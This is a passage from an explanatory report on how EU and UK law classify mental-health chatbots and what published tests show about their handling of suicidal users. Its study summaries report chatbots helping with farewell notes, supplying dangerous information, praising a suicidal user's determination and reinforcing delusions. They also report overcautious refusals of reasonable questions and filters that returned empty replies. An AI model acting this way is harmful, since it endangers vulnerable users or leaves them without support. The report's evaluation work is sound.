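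Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, and a wellness app could fall under one of them without being a device. The list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so it could cover an app that inferred distress from a user's voice, but not one that only analyzed text. It also includes systems that triage emergency patients. A chatbot that decided by itself whom to send to emergency services might count, while one that only displayed a helpline number almost certainly would not.

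### The new dates

The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, and set 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. EU legislators blamed the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The MDR has applied since May 2021, so a therapy chatbot already needs certification as a device.

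The delay could last much longer for some products. A system already on the market before its deadline has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. A chatbot maker could therefore launch in July 2028 and argue that each later update was minor. That argument would be hard to make if the maker replaced the whole language model, but the Omnibus does not specifically address that case.

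Medical device companies had hoped for more relief from the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament rejected this in May 2026. Instead, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because the device rules already give equivalent protection.

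A separate proposal to revise the MDR could matter more. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that a new Rule 11 would move some software into lower classes, where a notified body would no longer have to assess it. LexBlog points out that less software could then count as high-risk AI, because the AI Act's test depends on whether an outside assessment is required. The revision was still a proposal in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Cheaper certification might persuade some wellness companies to make medical claims openly, but moving crisis detectors into class I would remove the outside check on software whose errors could be fatal.

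### What covers a wellness chatbot

A chatbot that stays outside the MDR still has to follow several rules, and most of them already apply:

| Rule | In force | Who must follow it | What it does for a crisis-handling claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws on unfair commercial practices | Yes, under a 2005 directive | Anyone selling to consumers | Bans misleading claims |
| Ban on harmful manipulation, AI Act Article 5 | Yes, since 2 February 2025 | Chatbot makers and businesses that use the chatbot | Covers harmful deception by the chatbot |
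| Duties for general-purpose models, AI Act Chapter V | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | Developers of the underlying models | Gives the app's maker information about the model |
| Telling users they are talking to AI, AI Act Article 50 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Chatbot makers | Nothing directly |
| High-risk duties for AI devices | No, from 2 August 2028 | Makers of AI devices in class IIa or above | Nothing while the product is a wellness app |

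Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Makers must also mark generated text so that software can identify it. Products on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Telling users that they are dealing with AI may make them less likely to expect a person to come to their aid, but it doesn't inform them how often the chatbot misses a crisis.

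Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. Marsfeldt and colleagues contrast a reminder that lets a patient choose when to exercise with a message saying that skipping the exercises means failing their family. A companion chatbot that discouraged a suicidal user from calling a helpline so that the conversation would continue would be a much clearer violation. The ban would also plausibly cover a chatbot programmed to say help was on its way when nobody had been contacted. It would not cover a chatbot that simply failed to recognise a crisis.

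The duties for general-purpose models fall on developers such as OpenAI, not on the small firms that rent their models. Developers must document their models and explain the models' abilities and limits to businesses that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these duties specifically requires a test of how a model responds to a suicidal user. The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots built by the model's own developer, such as ChatGPT, while national authorities generally supervise apps that run on another company's model.

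Consumer law is the most useful of these rules for judging an advertisement. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, bans claims that are likely to mislead the average consumer and influence a purchase. If a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group, authorities consider the average member of that group instead. Courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims, so the maker of an untested crisis detector would have much the same problem as with the FTC. The directive doesn't require anyone to review the evidence before the product goes on sale.

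### Hotline numbers, alerts and counselling

Marsfeldt and colleagues examine how a crisis feature can turn a chatbot into a medical device. They designed a chatbot that collects health questionnaires from stroke survivors in the Czech Republic. One of these, the PHQ-9, screens for depression and asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Two design researchers listed the possible designs and assessed them against the law, then four legal scholars reviewed the results until the group agreed. The conclusions are informed opinion, not rulings, and the team warns that regulators may interpret the law differently.

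When patients filled in these questionnaires on paper and posted them, a clinician might not see the answers for weeks, and nobody expected an immediate response. A chatbot receives the answers at once, so ignoring them looks like neglect. If the chatbot is a device, the MDR requires its maker to deal with foreseeable risks. Even if it isn't, the maker may be liable under national law for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. But adding a safeguard may make the chatbot a device.

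| What the maker does | Likely position under the MDR | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the questions about self-harm | Does not by itself make the chatbot a device | May be negligent if the patients have a raised risk of suicide |
| Shows a standard message with a hotline number | Generally outside the MDR | Leaves the user to seek help |
| Alerts a clinician automatically | Device, probably class IIb | May override the user's wish not to involve anyone |
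| Provides crisis counselling by itself | Device, possibly class III | An error could be fatal |

The risk class for clinician alerts is debatable. Marsfeldt and colleagues compare these alerts to monitoring critical health parameters, but Rule 11 refers to physiological parameters such as heart activity, and a written answer about suicide isn't one. The part of the rule on information used to make decisions fits better. A strict reader might put alerts in class III, because a clinician who wrongly decided not to act could leave a patient to die.

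A hotline message is also a harder case for an ordinary chatbot. In the paper's example, a standard message follows a set question, whereas a wellness chatbot would have to infer the danger from whatever the user typed. In the same paper, Marsfeldt and colleagues argue that a chatbot moves towards being a device when it systematically evaluates what a user reports and recommends a course of action for that person. Showing the hotline number is harmless, but deciding who should see it begins to look like triage. A maker could avoid this problem by always showing the number to everyone, though people might then stop noticing it.

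The law gives companies an incentive to choose the weaker safeguard. A company that displays a hotline number can probably keep selling its chatbot as a wellness product, but one that pays a clinician to answer alerts may need clinical evidence, assessment by a notified body and, from August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk controls. A single alert function can bring the entire chatbot under these rules because an integrated system is classified by its riskiest function.

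There are good reasons to regulate software that sends alerts more strictly than software that only gives a telephone number. Alerts can bring a clinician into someone's life against their wishes, and false alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment. Patients and clinicians may also stop looking out for danger if they believe software is doing it. Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest asking users for consent before alerting anyone, but they point out that people who know about the alerts might hide suicidal thoughts, or report them to get care faster.

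This argument justifies checking alerts, but it doesn't justify leaving the hotline version unchecked. If both products have to recognise danger from a conversation, both can miss it, so the user isn't shown the hotline number or the clinician isn't alerted. The rules would make more sense if they required testing the detector in any product that relies on one, with extra requirements for what happens after an alarm.

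National liability law gives companies the opposite incentive, because a company that ignores an obvious threat of suicide may have to pay damages. But damages usually arise only after someone has been hurt, whereas a company must pay for certification before its first sale. A small company is likely to worry more about certification because that cost is certain.

Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest that companies could put a medical function in a separate certified module and leave the rest of the chatbot unregulated. This would work well for a questionnaire but is less promising for a crisis detector, which needs the whole conversation to detect growing danger. They also warn that regulators may reject an artificial separation and assess the product as a whole.

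### The example app

The example app's maker advertises "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". In the EU, "emotional support" would probably pass as a well-being claim. "Recognises a crisis" is more likely to bring the app under the MDR, because the definition of a device covers monitoring and predicting disease, and most readers would understand a crisis to include suicidal depression. The maker could reply, as it might to the FDA, that a crisis isn't a disease and that the app only shows a hotline number, but advertising that the app recognises crises weakens that defence.

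If a national authority decided that the app was a medical device, the maker would be selling it without certification, a more immediate problem than a misleading slogan. The MDR has no equivalent of the FDA's enforcement discretion for low-risk software. Rule 11 would probably put the app in class IIa or higher, and possibly class III, because a user who relied on a wrong result might not seek help. The maker would then have to show a notified body that the detector works. From August 2028, a new version would also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties.

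If the app stayed outside the MDR, the maker would still have to disclose that the chatbot is AI and keep evidence for its claims in case a consumer authority asked for it. "Gets you help" would still be misleading if the app only gave the user a helpline number. Adding a clinician would make the phrase true but would almost certainly make the app a medical device. The cheapest lawful course would be to advertise "emotional support, with helpline numbers in the app", as in the United States.

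### How the UK draws the line

The UK regulator, the MHRA, has published more specific guidance on mental health software than the EU has. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, first issued in February 2025 and last updated in July 2026, asks whether a product has a medical purpose and whether it does enough with data to count as a device. Predicting a crisis is one of its examples of a medical purpose, and an AI coach, companion or therapist easily passes the second test. The example app would therefore probably be a device in the UK if its maker claimed that it could predict a crisis. In another example, a company's website promises only better well-being, while its social media suggests that the product lowers the risk of depression. The company must either follow the device rules or remove the medical suggestions and make sure that nobody uses the product for a medical purpose. Use by the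 National Health Service also points to a medical purpose, which is relevant to Wysa, whose undated page describes its work for the service. The MHRA has since added AI therapy chatbots to its examples of incidents that makers of medical software may need to report, according to its *Digital Mental Health Newsletter*. But Great Britain still classifies devices under older EU rules, which put most software that doesn't diagnose anyone in class I. A therapy chatbot that needs a notified body in the EU may therefore need only its maker's own certification in Great Britain.

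## What tests of crisis handling have found

Neither the US state laws nor the EU's rules for wellness products require a company to publish how many crises its chatbot misses. Researchers have tested this themselves, usually by sending chatbots invented messages from people in distress. By late 2026, the leading general-purpose chatbots almost always suggested outside help when a user plainly said they wanted to die. They did worse when the user only hinted at suicide, turned down help or asked for something practical, such as help with a farewell note. Companion chatbots did much worse than general-purpose ones. Purpose-built apps have had little independent testing.

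### Early audits

In 2019, before chatbots could write fluent replies, Martinengo and colleagues checked 69 depression and suicide prevention apps against clinical guidelines. Only five offered all six kinds of support they looked for, such as a safety plan and access to emergency counselling. Six apps gave a helpline number that was wrong or didn't exist, and some of these had more than a million downloads.

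An auditor can check everything in an app with fixed content but has to test a chatbot by talking to it. Scienceline describes a later test in which researchers sent 29 chatbots messages from a simulated suicidal user and rated none adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. One chatbot responded to "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!" Another problem from 2019 also persisted, as 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave numbers for services in a different country.

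### Explicit and veiled messages

In 2025, a Stanford-led team, Moore and colleagues, wrote short messages from imaginary therapy clients with suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Ajmani and colleagues describe one in which the client mentioned a lost job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide, and GPT-4o answered it. In another, the client claimed to be already dead, and some replies did not correct them. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with about 80% at best for general-purpose models and less than 60% for commercial therapy bots. The messages were few and the models are now old, but this is one of the only studies to give all three groups the same test.

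The research organisation RAND tested how well chatbots distinguish levels of risk in questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions from very low risk, such as a request for statistics, to very high risk, where a direct answer could help someone die. RAND then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of them directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots' willingness to answer bore little relation to the clinicians' ratings. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer any question about suicide, which is also a failing when someone worried about a friend asks a reasonable question. PsyPost notes that the clinicians were a small convenience sample, that the study did not cover longer conversations, and that a chatbot may refuse because of a keyword,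 regardless of context.

In a larger study, *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gathered about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations, and drew a random test set of 2,044. An AI model sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or labelled them as no crisis. Five chatbot models then answered every message three times. The AI model that sorted the messages also scored each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and academics who had experienced mental illness.

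| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. A company that quoted only the first column for Grok 4 Fast would hide the fact that the model replied harmfully to about one in six self-harm messages. Grok's harmful replies often opened with a caution but then gave the dangerous information. The rates for violent thoughts and risk-taking are much less reliable because the test set had only about 20 messages of each kind.

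All five models had trouble with indirect messages. One user mentioned a finished farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were "gone". GPT-4o mini treated this as a resignation and produced a checklist that included returning company property. Each model received a single message with no history, so a careful person might also have been unsure what the user meant, but would probably have asked.

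Later tests suggest that chatbots still handle subtle signs of risk poorly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company mpathic's benchmark, in which psychologists held longer conversations with chatbots and gave both open and subtle signs of risk. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, found in August 2026 that recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user. In a few cases they also helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the troubling material in the same reply. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks for a hotline number.

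No setting for crisis detection is perfect. Novelists write about suicide, and a chatbot that treated all of them as patients would annoy many people and might teach users in real distress to disguise it better. But a company that advertises crisis recognition has taken on the job of telling novelists from users in distress, at least by having its chatbot ask.

### From recognising a crisis to acting on it

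A chatbot can notice a crisis and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 current models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The main team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, a clinician finalised a list of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance.

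The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4%. Model answers edited by clinicians earned 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the marking criteria and the chatbots could not. Most models were good at avoiding both harm and moralising. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising distress, but only 70.3% of those for directing the user to suitable help and 46% of those for calming the situation.

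When models fully recognised a crisis, they still missed at least one recommended step for getting help in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to a person, though often a generic one. The remaining 5.5% offered none, which works out to about 2% of all conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis. A claim that a chatbot "gets you help" would be roughly true of the other 98% if a phone number counts as help, but much less true if the user needs a specific service or a safety plan.

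Longer replies scored higher. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Longer replies may deserve some of this advantage, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 words.

Safety filters can also block the wrong conversations. One model's service returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations that followed an escalating pattern, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count each empty reply as a success.

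When a model's reply failed a criterion, Rein and colleagues also showed the model that reply next to one that met the criterion. The models usually picked their own, even though they could generally identify the better-scoring reply when given the criterion. Some of the lost marks may therefore reflect a difference between the models' and the clinicians' standards of good support, and the experiment cannot show whose standard is better. The clinicians' view deserves more weight until someone measures what happens to users.

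### When the user says no

People in a crisis often turn help down at first. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond to such refusals (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, refused each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

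All 2,550 conversations included a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how often they recommended help again after the user refused. Out of ten refusals, Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the recommendation after an average of 9.94 and Claude Opus 5.5 after an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half their conversations.

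How persistently a chatbot refers users to help is, by itself, a poor measure of care. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 2% asked what was stopping them, a question central to the training that teaches ordinary people to respond to a suicidal friend. The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

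Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. Ten identical suggestions could drive someone away, and a chatbot that keeps talking and checking on safety may do more good. The scripted user also never explained or softened a refusal, though real people do. Even so, the experiment shows that a perfect score on the first reply is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond over the next ten minutes.

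Other evidence on long conversations is limited. In DistressBench, models earned 74.2% of the marks in single exchanges and 68.5% in conversations of three to five user messages. The lower score may reflect harder cases rather than length, and clinicians agreed so poorly on when a conversation started to go wrong that Rein and colleagues withdrew their analysis of that question. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one Gemini model misbehave. The testers recorded a violation in 18 of them, most often excessive agreement with the user. Because the testers were trying to cause violations, this result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users.

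### Companion chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared companion and general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. Their framework has five stages of risk, from none to a suicide attempt, but they tested only two: suicidal thoughts and explicit planning. An AI model played six characters, including a teenage boy, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers used the public versions of the products, so the results reflect whatever instructions and safeguards the companies had added.

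A second AI model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply and marked any harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a harmful belief or helping with a plan. The table shows how many conversations received at least five marks.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
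| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The "Therapist" character did worst, though not by much, so its reassuring label did not mean safer responses. The companion products also did worse when the danger was clearer. Replika averaged 6 harmful marks per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the user was planning suicide. Depending on the character, Character.AI's chatbots fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about planning.

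Chatbots that recognised a risk did not reliably respond safely. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but had one of the worst harm rates, which rose to 100% when the user was planning suicide. A company could truthfully advertise that a chatbot like this recognises a crisis.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because the six experts who reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour did not check the AI judge's verdicts on the conversations. A third of them also disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", one of the harms that rose most at the planning stage. The gap between a companion chatbot and Claude Sonnet 5 is too large for these problems to explain, but the difference between 76.7% and 82.5% may mean little. The characters also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including its colloquial English, which may have affected some products more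 than others.

In a separate study, the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 popular chatbots in 75 simulated conversations in which a teenager needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or substance use. In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, the clinical psychologist Alison Giovanelli says that in some cases chatbots "just perform very, very poorly" for adolescents in crisis.

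### Old models and new

Transluce's evaluation is the best evidence on whether models are improving. It tested 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026 in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real use to make the simulated users more realistic. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and connected users with human support more often.

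*Between Help and Harm* found a similar result in a smaller comparison. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, often gave suicidal users a stock apology and a suggestion to seek professional help, while GPT-5 nano, from 2025, was more likely to offer specific resources and simple calming techniques.

Improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee improvement on another. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive model versions, and in all five the newer version stopped making referrals sooner. In OpenAI's two pairs, the average number of refusals before the chatbot stopped fell by about half. An app maker whose supplier switched to the newer model could therefore get a chatbot that was less likely to encourage a delusion but less likely to mention a helpline twice.

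Many tests, including the one by Nepal and colleagues, use the model through the interface for software developers, without the instructions and filters of a consumer app. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who put 30 questions about suicide to five models in early 2026, note that consumer apps may include extra safety controls. Transluce got special access to compare the two routes and found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, the consumer versions were not generally safer. That finding covers only the large companies' own chatbots, and a small company's app may have a different filter or none.

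### What companies report about themselves

The most detailed company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which is also the source of the 0.15% estimate for users who show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged that 91% of the replies met the company's own standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

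OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% does not measure how often suicidal users get a bad reply. It estimated that replies falling short of its standard had become 65% less common in real use, but it did not publish the rate before or after the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the update left hundreds of people a week with a poor reply or many thousands. The company also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, again on a test it had designed.

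OpenAI explained why its numbers are uncertain. Suicidal conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimates a lot, and a detector sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag harmless ones. Independent tests have since covered later OpenAI models, and GPT-5.5 was among the safer products in the Singapore study.

October Health's *Mental health concern recognition* is closer to what a small app maker might publish. The company tested its mental health companion, Luna, on 100 invented cases and reported that it passed them all, with an average score of 7.99 out of 8. One OpenAI model generated the replies and another was the main judge. Publishing such a test is better than publishing nothing, and October Health lists the test's limits. But a perfect pass rate may only mean the cases were too easy. OpenAI picks hard cases so that its models don't score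 close to 100%.

### Purpose-built products and the Therabot trial

Evidence that products such as Ash and Therabot work is still limited, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026). Evidence on how they handle crises is even more limited. The commercial therapy bots in the Stanford-led study did worse than general-purpose models. Limbic has published a score for its crisis detector, but clinicians also monitor its product.

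The strongest trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Users spent over six hours with it on average.

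Those are large effects, although a waiting list is an easy comparison, as the FDA's advisers pointed out. The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice.

The 15 safety interventions show that suicidal thoughts come up even when researchers screen for them, so they are likely to come up much more often in a consumer app that screens nobody. The interventions do not show how often Therabot failed, because staff may have contacted some people as a precaution after the chatbot had already responded well. To measure its failures, the team would have needed to record what the chatbot did before anyone stepped in and compare that with what a clinician would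 have wanted. The trial therefore supports a claim that Therabot, when monitored by people, can relieve symptoms in adults who aren't in crisis. It gives little support to a claim that an unmonitored product can handle crises.

### Who writes and applies the scoring rules

Clinicians helped write the rules for most of these tests, but AI models did nearly all the scoring.

| Test | The user's side | Who shaped the rules | Who scored |
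|---|---|---|---|
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Single messages from public datasets | Psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience | One AI model |
| Rein and colleagues | One to five messages by clinicians | A clinician for each conversation, editing an AI draft | Three AI models, by majority |
| Nepal and colleagues | A fixed script with up to ten refusals | Researchers and clinicians | Two AI models, for different measures |
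| Liao and colleagues | An AI model playing a character for 20 turns | Researchers, with six expert reviewers | One AI model |
| Transluce | 157 simulated users | Transluce, with over 30 clinical experts | Automated judges |
| OpenAI | Difficult conversations | OpenAI, with clinicians | Automated grader, and clinicians for some comparisons |

Using AI models as judges is less of a problem than it sounds. In *Between Help and Harm*, GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the five models tested, yet it gave its own replies the lowest average score. Its ratings were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while the two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Rein and colleagues got almost the same ranking of models when they replaced all three judges.

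Experts disagree about what counts as a crisis and what counts as a good reply. When one expert in *Between Help and Harm* labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. A detector can't be much more accurate than the people who decide what it should have detected, although experts agree much more about explicit suicidal intent.

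The rules also measure different things. A chatbot might reply to a suicidal message with an apology, a refusal to discuss it and a hotline number. RAND's test would count the refusal as safe if the question was dangerous, and Nepal and colleagues would record a referral. The same reply would get a middling score in *Between Help and Harm* for lacking warmth, and it would lose marks in DistressBench for doing nothing to calm the user. A company that could choose its test after seeing the reply could easily find one that the reply passed.

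### The example app

The example app's advertisement reads "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". If the app runs on a leading 2026 model, the published tests give some reason to expect it to respond when a subscriber writes that they want to die. They give much less reason to expect it to notice a possible crisis when a subscriber asks for help with a farewell letter without mentioning suicide.

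The maker can't rely on those results, because its app has its own instructions, may remember earlier conversations, and encourages people to keep confiding in it. These features make it more like a companion chatbot than the bare model that Nepal and colleagues tested. The claim "gets you help" also has less support than the first-reply figures suggest, because a lonely subscriber who answers "I'd rather talk to you" may never see the helpline number again, and the company has no staff to notice.

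## What evidence a crisis-handling claim needs

The example app's maker advertises "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". To back that up, the maker needs a separate study for each of four claims: the app notices a crisis, responds well, connects the user to help, and makes the user safer. The first and third claims are explicit in the advertisement. Most readers would infer the other two, and the FTC holds advertisers to what they imply.

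### Noticing a crisis

A crisis detector's sensitivity is the share of real crises it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-crises it doesn't flag. A maker needs both, because software that flagged every user would have perfect sensitivity. Overall accuracy is almost useless here. If 0.15% of users are at risk, software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of them.

A crisis detector should be tested on conversations that clinicians have labelled without seeing its output. Some should contain explicit statements about suicide and some only hints. Others should be harmless but look similar, such as questions from a crime writer or a worried friend.

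The clinicians' labels can't predict who will die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, no assessment predicts real-world suicide well. A claim that an app "recognises a crisis" can therefore only mean that it spots what a competent clinician would spot in the same conversation. A maker could also ask consenting users the Columbia scale's questions and compare their answers with the detector's results, which would identify people whose risk doesn't show in their messages.

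Companies often support a crisis-handling claim with a review of the alarms their software raised. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study by Slingshot AI, reports that clinicians confirmed the automated safeguards had escalated appropriately. Such a review shows how many alarms were false, but not how many crises the software missed.

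### One alert in eight

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk, a share close to OpenAI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose also that the detector has 95% sensitivity, which most people would call excellent.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users caught | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| At-risk users missed | 75 | 75 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
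| Share of alerts that are real | About one in eight | About three in five |

The false alarms outnumber the real ones in the first column because 998,500 users are not at risk, and 1% of them is 9,985 people. Whether this matters depends on what an alert does. Showing a helpline number to people who don't need it is a nuisance, but sending the police to all of them would be indefensible. If a clinician spent five minutes on each alert, the first detector would create about 950 hours of work a week, enough for 24 full-time staff, and the second about 200 hours, enough for five.

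The share of alerts that are real also depends on who uses the app, so a maker can't use another product's figure. If 1.5% of users were at risk, which is plausible for an app that people download because they feel bad, three in five alerts would be real at 99% specificity.

A claim of 99.9% specificity should also state whether it counts messages or people, since it could mean that the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 or one person in 1,000 who isn't at risk. If the figure is per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. Across the 998,500 users who aren't at risk, that comes to nearly 49,000 people a week.

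OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same arithmetic affects its 0.15% estimate. If that figure were a simple count of flagged users, a detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, so most of the 0.15% could be mistakes.

The missed users are the hardest to find. With 99% specificity, the 75 missed users are among roughly 988,600 people the software didn't flag, or about one in 13,000. A maker that picked 10,000 of those people at random and read their conversations would have about an even chance of finding none of the missed users. It would do better to focus on conversations that nearly triggered an alarm, and to test the detector separately on cases clinicians have already labelled.

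### How many test cases are enough

October Health's companion passed all 100 of its invented cases. A chatbot that misses 3% of crises would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, since 0.97 to the 100th power is about 0.05. By the usual statistical convention, a perfect score on 100 cases therefore doesn't rule out a true miss rate of about 3%. For the app with 1,500 users at risk, that could mean missing 45 people in crisis a week.

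When a test finds no errors, three divided by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1%, or 15 people a week, therefore takes about 300 cases with no miss. With up to eight misses in 300, a maker could still support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 5%. Showing 99.9% specificity takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarm, but these are easier to get because nearly all of an app's ordinary traffic is harmless.

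All of this assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Messages from one simulated conversation aren't independent, because they come from the same imaginary person, writing in the same way, and each follows from the last. A chatbot that has recognised danger in the fourth message will still have its own reply in its context when it reads the fifth. A detector that doesn't understand this person's slang will probably miss the danger throughout the conversation.

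Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of messages by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of messages in each conversation and *r* measures how alike the results within a conversation are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, 15 conversations of 20 messages make 300 messages. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 10.5 and the test is equivalent to about 29 independent cases. A perfect score is then still consistent with a miss rate of about 10%, or 150 people a week, instead of the 15 people a week for 300 independent messages. A perfect score also makes it impossible to estimate *r*, because every result is the same, so it is safer to count conversations than messages.

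Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, collected 700 replies from each of three OpenAI models but averaged the ten replies in each conversation, which left 70 results per model. Even 70 may overstate the evidence, because the conversations came from 14 scripts run five times each. Only two of the scripts were about a crisis. Repeating a script shows how consistent a chatbot is, but not how it would treat a different person.

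### Responding well

A crisis-handling claim needs evidence of the share of conversations in which the chatbot does what clinicians agreed beforehand it should do, with harmful replies counted separately. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, is a good public example. It grades whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and stays within the limits of an AI. The grade for each is based on the chatbot's worst behavior.

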